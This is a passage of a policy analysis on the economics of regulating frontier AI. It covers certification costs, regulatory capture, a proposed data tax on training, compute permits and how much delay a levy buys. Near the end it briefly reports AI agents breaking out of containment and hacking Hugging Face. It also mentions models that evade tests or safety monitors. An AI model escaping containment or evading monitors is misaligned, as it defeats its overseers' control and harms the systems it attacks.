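|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $10 million | 20% | $5 million |
| $100 million | $10 million | 10% | $10 million |
| $500 million | $10 million | 2% | $50 million |
| $5 billion | $10 million | 0.2% | $500 million |

The levy and the certificate cost the same at a budget of $100 million, so companies with smaller budgets would prefer the levy and those with larger budgets would prefer the certificate. At $5 billion the certificate is $490 million cheaper, so a large developer could support certification to avoid the tax, whatever it thought about safety.

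A review also takes time. If a model stays competitive for six months, a 30-day wait uses up a sixth of that. A large company can keep selling its other products in the meantime, but a start-up with one model may have nothing else to sell.

The levy is less neutral than the table suggests. Suppose a start-up buys a chip for $30,000, while Google has a comparable one made for $10,000. A 10% tax on what each paid would cost the start-up $3,000 and Google $1,000. Tax officials could use an estimated market price instead, but Google would have good reason to dispute the estimate.

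Some of the best evidence on fixed costs comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018 and applies to small companies as well as large ones. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside technology vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used for jobs such as advertising and measuring traffic. A week after the law took effect, websites were using 15% fewer vendors for visitors in the EU. They were more likely to keep large vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained relative to other vendors.

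The overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, though it lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely. The study also measured websites' choice of suppliers rather than the cost of paperwork, and a well-known supplier may have looked legally safer. The same is probably true of AI. A hospital or bank that has to answer for the model it uses may choose a famous developer, even if a smaller one holds the same certificate.

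Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found a much larger effect in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. Using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019, they found that the GDPR drove out about a third of available apps, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. By modelling the market with and without the GDPR, they estimated that it reduced consumers' benefit from apps by about a third.

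These numbers shouldn't be applied to frontier AI. Many apps are hobby projects that earn almost nothing, so a few days of legal work can end them, whereas a company training a frontier model has already raised a great deal of money. The paper's reasoning about entry is more relevant. Nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a rule that halves the number of attempts also removes some that would have succeeded. The same is probably true of small AI laboratories, though there are far fewer of them to count.

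Medical devices are a partial counterexample. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, compared the US Food and Drug Administration's approval times for the first high-risk device of a new type and for the ones that followed. The first devices took 7.2 months, or 34%, longer, which implies roughly 28 months against 21. Stern estimated that the extra delay cost more than 7% of the total cost of bringing such a device to market.

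The technology's novelty explained little of the difference in approval times. Approval became faster once the agency published objective guidelines, so later entrants benefited from what the regulator had learned by reviewing the pioneers. If AI worked the same way, the leading laboratories would go through the first confused reviews, and their challengers would get a settled procedure.

But Hassabis wants to update the tests perhaps every quarter, so the procedure may never settle, and each new model could be a pioneer. Stern also found that small firms were less likely to be pioneers, as one would expect if delay strains their finances more. The study is therefore evidence against a first-mover advantage, but not against an advantage for large firms.

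### Who writes the standard

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its regulator for the industry's benefit. It can make a standard too lenient on the companies that helped write it, or too hard for their competitors to meet. A lenient certificate is usually easy to get and keeps few competitors out, so these are separate problems, though people often treat them as one.

Experts on AI policy seem to worry more about lenient rules. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 of them for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. The interviewees were mainly concerned that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that gave some goals too much weight over others. Fifteen said companies exert influence by setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and 10 influence over academic research. Interviews with 17 people can't establish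 how often the outcomes they fear occur.

FINRA's record partly supports those fears. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, FINRA's former enforcement chief, who has said some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to obey the rules. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokers as "restricted", but it labelled none in the first year. SLCG, a consultancy that advises law firms on securities cases, found at least 13 firms it thought deserved the label.

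An AI body might find it harder to be strict than FINRA does. FINRA can expel one of its 3,000 members without much effect on its income. If five laboratories shared the cost of SAFA equally and one left after a harsh review, SAFA would lose 20% of its budget.

A standard that is too hard for competitors to meet can be difficult to recognise, because there may be good safety reasons for it. Hassabis's suggested best practices include watermarking AI-generated images with a hidden signal that software can detect. Google has had its own watermarking system, SynthID, since 2023, so the requirement would require little new work from it. A developer that publishes its weights can't fully comply, because users can remove the watermarking step. Hassabis also wants models to produce reasoning that people can read. This would help examiners, but it would shut out a competitor whose model reasoned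 more efficiently in some other form.

This can happen without bad faith, because engineers who help write a test will naturally draw on the methods they know. Hassabis seems aware of the problem and wants the body to eventually develop its own secret tests, after a period of consulting the laboratories. The purpose stated in the essay is to keep developers from tuning their models to known questions, but the body's own tests would also reduce the companies' influence over the content.

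Companies do sometimes use private standards bodies to shut out competitors. In 1980 the association responsible for the US National Electrical Code was due to vote on whether to permit plastic conduit, the pipe that protects wires in buildings. The code was privately written, but many state and local governments had made it law, so a rejection would keep plastic conduit out of much of the market. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. A manufacturer of plastic conduit sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that the antitrust laws could apply to such tactics.

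SAFA's standards could become similarly important if governments, insurers or large customers demanded its certificate. SAFA's scope is already in dispute. Li says that Meta and many open-source developers would probably not face the first round of evaluations, but SAFA would write the benchmarks that determine whether its rules cover them later. Some people in the industry fear that open-source developers will have trouble influencing those benchmarks.

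A company also gains influence by defining the problem. Tech Policy Press argues that Google's white paper reserves special treatment for frontier risks, such as threats to national security, and leaves more familiar harms largely to existing law. This division has a technical justification, but it would also let an industry-funded body help decide which harms need a new regulator.

Levies are open to the same kind of influence, and large firms have won exemptions from US tariffs on chips. But a tax exemption is fairly easy to spot, since outsiders can estimate the lost revenue. It is harder to see that a safety test favours one company's methods, because an outsider has to understand both the test and the methods.

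### A small pool of experts

The people best qualified to examine a frontier model have mostly worked at a frontier laboratory, and could return for much higher pay. The names suggested for SAFA show how small the field is. The companies have reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan to be chief executive, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Krishnan was a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and then a White House adviser on AI until June 2026.

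Li's list of possible scientific advisers includes Beth Barnes, who founded the model-testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI, the government's testing centre. If SAFA hired Christiano, he could have ties to a developer, the government's testing centre and the industry-backed certification body at the same time. SAFA had not yet approached everyone on the list, and some may no longer be under consideration.

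Such connections don't make anyone corrupt, and a former laboratory employee knows where the weak points are. Barnes and Christiano are respected largely because of their safety research. But an examiner who shares the laboratories' assumptions may not think to question them, or may go easy on a future employer. A start-up without former colleagues among the examiners may also take longer to learn what they really want.

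Research on patents offers some evidence for this. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them and were more lenient towards other prospective employers. The comparison with AI is fairly close, because patent examiners judge technical applications one at a time, with considerable discretion. An AI examiner would have fewer possible employers, each with more money to offer.

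Banning people with industry ties also has a drawback, because a centre that rules out former laboratory staff has very few candidates to choose from. Kahn reports that the Trump administration replaced its first choice to run CAISI because the candidate had once worked for Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. Kahn gives no reason for the resignation, and it may have had nothing to do with the ban.

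### Concentration as a safety problem

Many people would accept more expensive AI and a less competitive industry if certification made AI safer. But some critics of certification think that concentrating the industry in fewer companies would itself make AI more dangerous.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientists behind the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argue that licensing would leave fewer companies supplying models. More products would then depend on the same few models and share their flaws. Suppose every hospital uses the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance that a serious hidden fault in it affects all the hospitals at once. If the hospitals were instead split evenly among ten independent models with the same fault rate, the chance that at least one model fails would rise to nearly 10%, but each failure would affect only a tenth of the hospitals.

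Which of these is better depends on whether society can cope with the smaller failures. Real models also aren't fully independent, since developers use similar data and methods. The argument works best for ordinary faults and security holes. It doesn't help much with models that can design a pathogen, because one bad release is enough to cause a disaster, and having more developers makes such a release more likely.

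Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, opposed the licensing proposal by Anderljung and colleagues because of its effect on political power. In his reply, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he argued that if only a few companies may build the most powerful models, their staff will have full access to them while the public gets restricted products. If the models are as powerful as the supporters of licensing believe, this would give a small group enormous power, and ambitious or ruthless people would try to take it. Howard would regulate harmful uses instead and leave development open.

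Howard and Anderljung's group disagree mainly about whether wide access to AI models helps attackers or defenders more. In software security it could help either side more, since a model that finds a flaw helps both the person who exploits it and the person who repairs it. With biological weapons, defence is slower and more expensive than attack, so wide access looks much riskier.

Howard's objection also applies to some levies. A flat levy doesn't forbid anyone from building a model, but a levy that rises steeply with the size of the training run could mean that only a few rich companies can afford to build the largest models.

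### Exemptions and the fight over SB 1047

Supporters of certification reply that the start-up with a $50 million budget would usually be exempt. It would have fallen below the cost threshold in California's SB 1047, and probably below the revenue threshold for SB 53's heaviest duties. Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities.

An exemption based on compute is easy to check with arithmetic. An Nvidia H100 chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second needs about 69 million hours to perform 10^26 operations, the compute threshold in SB 53. At $2 an hour, that comes to about $140 million. For a developer who crosses the threshold, a $10 million certificate would add about 7% to that cost, which is noticeable but unlikely to stop the project.

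Hassabis's exemption is less secure because it depends on benchmark scores. A developer whose model performs well would face the full review, however little it had spent. The Chinese company DeepSeek put the rental cost of the final training run for its V3 model, released in 2024, at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. A $10 million certificate would have cost nearly twice as much as that run. Cheap, capable models make a threshold hard to design because they are the most promising competitors but also a serious gap in any safety rule based on spending.

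Supporters also point out that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic asked for changes and later wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. They argue that opposition from most of these incumbents is hard to explain if safety rules protect them so well.

The big companies' opposition to SB 1047 is good evidence against the simplest version of the capture theory, in which they welcome any rule that small companies can't afford. But the bill would have let the attorney general sue them, and they wouldn't have controlled the standard. Two years later Google and OpenAI were helping to build a body that they would pay for and help run. A company might do this to capture its regulator, or because it honestly believed its engineers understood the tests better than state officials did.

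Incumbents also differ in their interests. Meta opposed both SB 1047 and pre-release review, and Nvidia, which earns more when more companies buy chips, resisted new AI regulation. A rule that suits Google may hurt Meta, so knowing that a company is an incumbent isn't enough to predict which rules it will support.

### Public funding and conflict-of-interest rules

Changing who pays and chooses the examiners can also limit capture. Safety claims about AI now rest on companies' own tests or on evaluators that the companies select, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). The federation wants an independent clearinghouse to accredit evaluators and fund their work. Pielemeier and colleagues report that Anthropic has proposed assigning assessors to companies at random, so that assessors can't win business by being lenient.

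A small levy on compute could pay for the reviews. Suppose two developers have compute budgets of $5 billion and $50 million, and reviewing each developer costs $10 million. A levy of about 0.4% on both budgets would raise the $20 million needed. The large developer would pay about $19.8 million and the small one about $200,000, instead of $10 million each. The small developer would still have to pay its own staff to prepare for the review, so some of the fixed cost would remain. The large developer would also object to paying for its competitor's review.

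Congress created a similar body for auditing in 2002, after the Enron scandal. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Listed companies pay for most of its budget through a fee that rises with their market value. The SEC appoints the board's five members, and exactly two must be accountants or former accountants, so the profession can't hold a majority.

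These rules protected the board better than they protected its staff. The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the board and used them and their former colleagues to obtain confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Anderljung and colleagues propose that regulators wait before joining companies they have overseen. This might have helped in KPMG's case, but a waiting period also makes the regulator's job less attractive to people whom a laboratory would readily hire.

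Public funding doesn't protect a regulator from politicians. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator under White House control. The disputes over CAISI's leadership and the improvised restrictions of June 2026 make worry about political control reasonable. A regulator that depended on the president's favour could hurt a developer more than the cost of a $10 million certificate would, and it might target an incumbent as easily as a start-up.

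## A fee on large training runs to slow AI development

A government could try to slow the development of powerful AI models by making every large training run more expensive, instead of examining models one at a time. Few people have worked out such a fee in detail, because most supporters of AI taxes want revenue. One exception is the "data tax", a proposal from a 2023 hackathon on AI governance. Its purpose was to slow progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and so reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

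### How the data tax works

The tax depends on how much data a developer uses and how many parameters the model has. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets. The charge for a model is:

charge = (parameters × bytes of data × rate) − allowance

The charge can't fall below zero. The rate varies with the type of data, since images take up many more bytes than text. The proposal calls the allowance a "cap", but it works as a tax-free amount that exempts small models.

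A developer who trains an existing model further pays the charge for the finished model minus the charge for the model it started with. This prevents developers from avoiding the charge by splitting a training run into stages. Suppose the allowance is $1 million and a run would owe $10 million before deducting it. If each stage had its own allowance, a developer could split the run into ten stages of $1 million each and pay nothing. Under the subtraction rule, the ten bills still total $9 million.

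The proposal's main example is GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text. Ignoring the allowance, a rate of $1.27 × 10^-16 per parameter per byte would produce a fee of $1 billion, about 200 times what the training run cost. At the same rate, the fee for a skin cancer detection model with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images would be 73 cents. The fee therefore separates very large models from small specialised ones without anyone having to judge their purpose.

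The amount of data is harder to define than the example suggests. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 lists its main web collection as 45 terabytes before filtering and 570 gigabytes after. Counting only the filtered text would cut the bill from $1 billion to about $13 million. Developers would also have a strong reason to filter more, which tends to improve a model.

For text, the data tax is close to a flat tax on compute. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, and a token of English averages about four bytes. At the rate in the GPT-3 example, the tax on a training run of 10^26 FLOP would be about $8.5 billion, or 60 times the $140 million cost of the computing time.

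The proposal favours a flat rate per parameter over steeper versions, in which the fee rises faster than the model's size. Suppose officials set a prohibitive fee of $1 trillion at the size they think AGI requires, and then someone finds a way to build it with half the parameters. The flat-rate fee would fall to $500 billion, which is still prohibitive, but a very steep fee could fall by a factor of a million. Mowshowitz, who wants a steep tax on training, would therefore need to know quite precisely how large a dangerous model is.

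Mowshowitz makes a better case for taxing training rather than use. A fixed tax on each request to a finished model would encourage developers to build the most powerful model possible, to make each request worth the tax. Training runs are also easier to find than uses, and if officials miss one, they can still ask for proof of payment once the model is on the market. The hackathon proposal would require developers to record how much data passes through their chips, perhaps under an international body. Neither method helps if a model causes harm before the tax is due.

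### Whether the fee falls on the right developer

When the data tax proposal appeared online, one reader objected that AI risk doesn't resemble pollution. A thousand motorists do about a thousand times as much harm as one, so each should pay the same tax on a litre of petrol. In AI, the first company to reach a new level of capability may cause most of the added risk, and a company that later builds a similar model may add little.

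Suppose the first model of its kind causes an expected $3 billion of harm, and two later ones cause $100 million each. If all three are the same size, the data tax might charge each developer $1 billion. The first developer would pay a third of the expected harm from its model, and the other two would each pay ten times the expected harm from theirs.

The same reader suggested basing the fee on how a model compares with the best one so far. A developer might pay nothing for a model below 30% of the leading model's parameter count, and above that pay in proportion to the excess. But the reader thought that requiring permission from an international body would target the problem better. Perhaps five companies had a realistic chance of reaching AGI first, and no more than 20 could meaningfully advance the field. A tax is most useful when there are too many polluters for officials to deal with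 separately, and officials could easily deal with 20 companies.

The objection is strongest for dangers that a single model can create, such as escaping its developer's control. It is weaker for misuse, because each additional company with a dangerous model might release it carelessly. Followers also pressure the leader to hurry, so a tax that slowed them could make the leader more cautious, even if the followers' models added no new capability.

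The data tax would also favour incumbents, as its proposers admitted. Companies would owe nothing for large models they had already trained, while newcomers would have to pay the tax to catch up. The proposers suggested using the revenue to narrow this gap.

Other readers worried that a developer could evade the tax by renting servers in a country without it, or by training several smaller models and combining them. The proposers doubted that anyone could build AGI from separately trained parts. They said less about a developer who trains a large model abroad and uses its answers to train a smaller one at home. That developer would owe tax only on the smaller model's size and data.

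### Prices and quantities

Economists have a standard way of choosing between a fee and a limit, from Martin Weitzman's 1974 paper *Prices vs. Quantities*. If the regulator knew everyone's costs and benefits exactly, it could get the same result with either. When it is uncertain about them, a fee fixes the price but leaves the quantity uncertain, and a limit does the opposite.

Suppose a developer would use 15 units of compute for a training run without a fee, where a unit is 10^26 FLOP, and the regulator wants it to use 10. The regulator expects a fee of $50 million per unit to be enough. If compute turns out to be worth $40 million more per unit to the developer than the regulator thought, the developer will use 14 units. If it is worth $40 million less, the developer will use only 6. With a limit of 10 units instead of a fee, the developer would use 10 in both cases.

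Which mistake is worse depends on how fast the harm grows. Weitzman's formula for the average advantage of a fee over a limit can be written as:

advantage = s² × (c − b) / (2 × c²)

Here, s is the typical size of the regulator's error about the value of compute, c is how much the value of a unit falls with each unit used, and b is how much the harm from a unit rises with each unit used. In the example, s is $40 million and c is $10 million. If b is $2 million, the fee is better by $64 million on average, because it lets the developer use more compute when compute is especially valuable. If b is $50 million, the limit is better by $320 million on average.

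A catastrophic threshold is an extreme case of rising harm. If 12 units are fairly safe and 13 could produce a model that nobody can control, a limit is clearly better than a fee, because a fee that results in 14 units has failed however much money it raises.

The argument holds only if the regulator knows roughly where the threshold is. If it could be anywhere between 5 and 105 units, with equal probability, each extra unit in that range adds one percentage point to the risk of crossing the threshold. The expected harm per unit is therefore constant, and Weitzman's rule favours a fee. But for a big enough catastrophe, a correctly set fee has much the same effect as a ban. If crossing the threshold would do $1 trillion of damage, for example, the right fee would be $10 billion per unit, which hardly any developer would pay.

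Compute is also likely to become more dangerous as it becomes more valuable, since a breakthrough that makes it more useful to developers may also make the resulting models more dangerous. A fixed fee would then let developers buy more compute just when they should buy less. In Weitzman's analysis, such a link strengthens the case for a limit rather than a fee.

### Approval, testing and liability

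A limit on compute still treats a careful developer the same as a careless one. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles used an economic model to study rules for individual algorithms when nobody knows in advance how much harm an algorithm will do to outsiders. They found that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing is enough to produce the best outcome for society.

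Approval falls short partly because a developer can still choose the worse of two models that both pass. In a simplified example, a developer can build a safe model worth $100 million, or a riskier one worth $110 million with a 0.3% chance of doing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $30 million, so the riskier model is worth only $80 million to society. A regulator who approves anything with more benefit than harm would pass both, and the developer would choose the riskier one for the extra $10 million.

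If the developer had to pay for all the damage, it would choose the safe model. But a company worth $1 billion can't pay $10 billion, so its expected bill for the risky model is $3 million. That leaves $107 million, so it would still choose the risky model. Guerreiro and colleagues found that when testing is cheap, mandatory tests combined with liability come close to the best outcome, even if developers can't pay for all the harm they do. Tests catch some dangerous models before release, and liability gives developers a reason to avoid building them.

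Much depends on how cheap and informative the tests are. Tests for cyberattacks may be good enough, but a test that a model can recognise and evade would be much less useful. Liability is also a weak safeguard against a disaster that would leave no working courts.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023) makes a different argument for slow adoption. In their model, a new technology raises productivity but might turn out to be disastrous, and society learns over time whether it is. The best policy is to adopt it slowly at first and faster later, as people become more confident that it is safe. If the possible damage is proportional to the productivity gains, society should adopt a technology more slowly the faster it improves, because more is at stake while people are still learning.

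Companies that don't bear all the damage from a technology will adopt it too fast. Acemoglu and Lensman found that a rule applied equally to every sector helps but is generally not enough, because some sectors carry more risk than others. A flat fee on training is such a rule, since it makes a model more expensive whether customers use it to write advertisements or to run a power station. Their analysis supports slowing adoption, but rules for particular uses would slow it where delay matters most.

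### Tradable compute permits

A cap-and-trade system combines a limit with a price. The government fixes a total quantity and distributes permits for it, and companies that need more permits buy them from those that need fewer. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes such a system for AI, modelled on the carbon markets of Europe and California.

The proposal aims to save energy and help smaller companies compete, and it would cover only the running of finished models for customers. It describes a cap on all AI development as harsh and damaging to research. The system therefore wouldn't slow training directly. It might free some chips for training, although it would also reduce the income that pays for training.

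Each company would receive free power permits equal to its computing output times a benchmark for power per operation times an adjustment factor. If a company performs 100 units of computation, the benchmark is 0.9 and the adjustment factor is 1, it gets 90 permits. A company that needs only 80 can sell the other ten or save them for later years. The government could lower the adjustment factor for companies that broke the rules or abused a monopoly.

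This is a weak cap, because a company that doubles its output to 200 units gets 180 permits. Bornstein and Bedi chose the method to keep companies from moving abroad. A regulator worried about dangerous models would have to fix the total number of permits instead.

Bornstein and Bedi prove, using a simple model of what compute is worth, that companies would use less of it under their permit system. Without permits, a company uses (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) operations, where a is the cost of an operation and k describes how quickly errors fall as compute rises. With permits trading at price b, it uses (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)). If k is 1, a permit price equal to 15% of the cost of an operation reduces compute use by 7%, and a price equal to that cost reduces it by 29%.

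The result doesn't depend on how many permits companies receive for free. A company that uses a free permit gives up the chance to sell it, so the permit discourages compute use as much as a tax equal to the permit's price, but the company keeps the money it would have paid in tax. The proof assumes that each company's allocation is fixed. If a company expected that using more compute this year would earn it more free permits next year, it would have less reason to cut back.

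A permit system for training would need to limit the compute used in each run as well as the total. If the government issued permits for 10^28 FLOP a year, one company could buy them all and train a model with 20 times the compute of Grok 4. Giving out permits for free based on past use would favour incumbents, and auctioning them would favour the richest companies.

Bornstein and Bedi also mention a deposit that might suit safety better. A developer would pay before training and get the money back with interest if its model caused no safety problems for a set period. Because the developer would cover its liability in advance, it couldn't escape it by going bankrupt. The deposit would have to be large to cover a serious disaster, and start-ups would find it harder to raise than Google would.

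### How much delay a levy buys

The delay a levy causes depends on how fast AI is improving anyway. Researchers often measure that pace with effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. A developer that doubles its chips and finds a way to train the same model with half the operations has four times the effective compute.

Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and a levy raises the cost of compute by a fraction t. The developer can buy only 1/(1 + t) as much as before. If effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, the time it needs to make up the shortfall is:

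delay in years = ln(1 + t) / ln(G)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If costs double and effective compute grows fourfold a year, the delay is ln(2)/ln(4), or six months.

Growth in effective compute includes algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let developers reach the same capability with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale to compare models that had not been tested on the same benchmarks. It estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If the compute used in the largest training runs also grows fourfold a year, roughly the pace of the past decade, G is 24.

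*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found much slower progress. Patel and Han trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplying the two gives an efficiency gain of about 44 times, or 1.9 times a year.

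Their experiments went up to only 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the threshold in SB 53, and left out the later stages of training. Small experiments can also miss part of the gain because some methods work better at larger scales, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* The figure is probably too low for frontier models.

More recent evidence suggests that progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the change in April 2024. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that an independent analysis in November 2026 found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Outsiders can't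 easily check such findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

The last row of the table assumes that a developer now makes as much progress in six months as it would in a year at G = 24.

| Assumption | G | Delay if costs double | Delay if costs rise 15% |
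|---|---|---|---|
| Compute grows fourfold, no algorithmic progress | 4 | 6 months | 37 days |
| Algorithms improve 1.9-fold (Patel and Han) | 7.5 | 4.1 months | 25 days |
| Algorithms improve sixfold (Ho and colleagues) | 24 | 2.6 months | 16 days |
| Twice as fast as the row above | 576 | 1.3 months | 8 days |

One measurement would imply even shorter delays. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examined figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the model's loss measures how badly it predicts. Since February 2026, the loss had fallen about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 to 2025. If loss tracks the logarithm of effective compute, the delay from doubling costs would shrink from 2.6 months to 11 days.

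That reading is hard to believe because, with a starting G of 24, it implies that effective compute now grows more than a billionfold a year. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so part of the fall might come from newer training data that resembles this code more closely. Measures of capability didn't speed up as much, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

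Even the longer delays are small compared with the differences between developers. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models in late 2025 were within about 0.2 points of each other on their scale. The best score was rising by 0.55 points a year, so the gap was a little over four months. At G = 24, a levy that doubled costs in one country would delay its leading developer by less than that, but could easily let a foreign rival overtake it.

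### Testing the assumptions

The assumption of a fixed budget is the weakest part of the formula. The data tax would charge about $8.5 billion for a run of 10^26 FLOP. If a developer's entire budget were the $140 million that the compute costs, the formula gives a delay of almost 16 months at G = 24. But if OpenAI paid the tax out of its $50 billion compute budget for 2026 and cut everything else in proportion, it would lose about 17% of its compute and be delayed by about three weeks. A company that could raise another $8.5 billion from investors might lose no time.

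A fee that doubled the price of such a run would cost OpenAI $140 million, or 0.3% of its compute budget. Developers use most of their compute for work other than a single final training run, such as experiments and serving customers. To have much effect, a fee has to cover that work too or be many times the cost of the run.

Sellers may also absorb the tax. If chip factories are already working at full capacity, a tax won't reduce the number of chips they make in the short run. Developers would still buy them all, and Nvidia or its suppliers would accept a lower price before tax. The tax would then cause almost no delay in AI development until lower profits discouraged companies from building new factories.

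Other effects would make the delay longer. The formula treats compute and algorithms as independent, but some techniques help more in larger training runs. Davidson gives the invented example of a technique that improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10^20 FLOP and fourfold at 10^25. If its benefit rose steadily between those sizes, halving a developer's compute would also reduce the benefit by about 7%, and the delay would increase from 2.6 to 2.9 months. Several such techniques would lengthen the delay further.

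Researchers also need compute to discover better algorithms. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities, but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If doubling the cost of compute slowed algorithmic progress from sixfold to fivefold a year, then after three years a developer would be nearly five months behind where it would have been without the cost increase. If algorithmic progress did not slow, the delay would be 2.6 months.

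Expensive compute can also work against a slowdown. Bornstein and Bedi argue that American restrictions on chip exports encouraged Chinese developers such as DeepSeek to find more efficient methods. They see this as a reason to put a price on compute, since efficient AI uses less energy. It is a drawback for anyone who wants to slow AI down, because a levy would reward research into using less compute, which makes the levy less effective, and other developers could copy the results.

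It isn't clear which effect is larger. Companies with billions of dollars at stake already have good reasons to be efficient, so a 15% levy probably wouldn't change their research much, though a doubling might.

A constant levy also delays progress only once. After that delay, effective compute grows as fast as before, unless research slows. To halve the rate of progress at G = 24, with no effect on research, a levy would have to raise the cost of compute almost fivefold every year, to about 118 times the untaxed cost after three years. No legislature is likely to pass such a tax, and if one did, developers would have a very strong incentive to leave.

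Ordering a developer to wait is simpler than imposing a levy. In November 2026 Anthropic voluntarily delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). At G = 24, a levy would have to raise costs by 44% to cause the same delay. This comparison overstates the effect of a pause, since staff can keep improving their methods while they wait and catch up later. But a government that wants six weeks for a particular test can order exactly that, whereas it would have to guess what levy would produce the same delay.

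The revenue may be worth more than the sixteen-day delay, which would achieve little by itself. If OpenAI kept its compute budget at $50 billion and a levy raised its costs by 15%, the government would collect about $6.5 billion a year from that company. Under the data tax proposal, some of the proceeds could go to safety research. Several billion dollars could pay for a great deal of research, if there were enough good researchers to hire.

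### Why compute thresholds lose their meaning

A fee on large training runs needs a definition of "large". A threshold of 10^26 FLOP, like the one in SB 53, would miss most of the 2026 Claude models. backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that these models' compute totals already include the training that follows pretraining, so a broader definition of training wouldn't catch them.

In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic had said "most", and guessed that its largest models used more, so a threshold of 10^26 FLOP might cover the most capable ones. Nesov also guessed that methods developed during 2026 had roughly tripled training efficiency. A model that originally took 3 × 10^26 FLOP would then take about 10^26 to reproduce.

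This matters for international agreements as well as taxes. backslashN worried about plans that would let developers publish better algorithms, on the theory that inspectors could watch every data centre big enough to use them dangerously. If developers need less compute than planners assumed, a group could use the algorithms in a data centre too small for inspectors to watch.

Algorithmic progress makes any fixed threshold less effective over time. At a sixfold yearly improvement, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 1.7 × 10^25 after a year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. The cost of renting the chips would fall from $140 million to $23 million and then to about $4 million. At Patel and Han's slower rate, the cost would still be about $40 million after two years. Legislators could lower the threshold each year, but it would soon cover universities and small companies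 whose models were far behind the frontier.

A threshold that moves with the leading model, as the data tax's critic suggested, avoids this problem but needs a good measure of which model is leading. Parameter count isn't a good measure, and neither is pretraining loss, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 as a basis for common limits on development.

Kaplan replied, according to Faisal, by comparing several OpenAI models on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and developers reward it for good results. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of them but scored only 137. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

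The data tax has the same weakness. During reinforcement learning, a model produces much of its own training material, so officials would have to decide whether to tax that material as data and at what rate. If they exempted it, developers would pretrain smaller models and rely more on reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that limiting only pretraining could have this effect, and that heavier reinforcement learning might be less safe.

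Thresholds based on harm can miss important cases too. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that when OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, California decided the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

Kaplan would replace a single limit on loss with a score for the finished model's capabilities, tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies to check the results. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds figures on how a company divides its compute among activities, which would be useful to a tax office.

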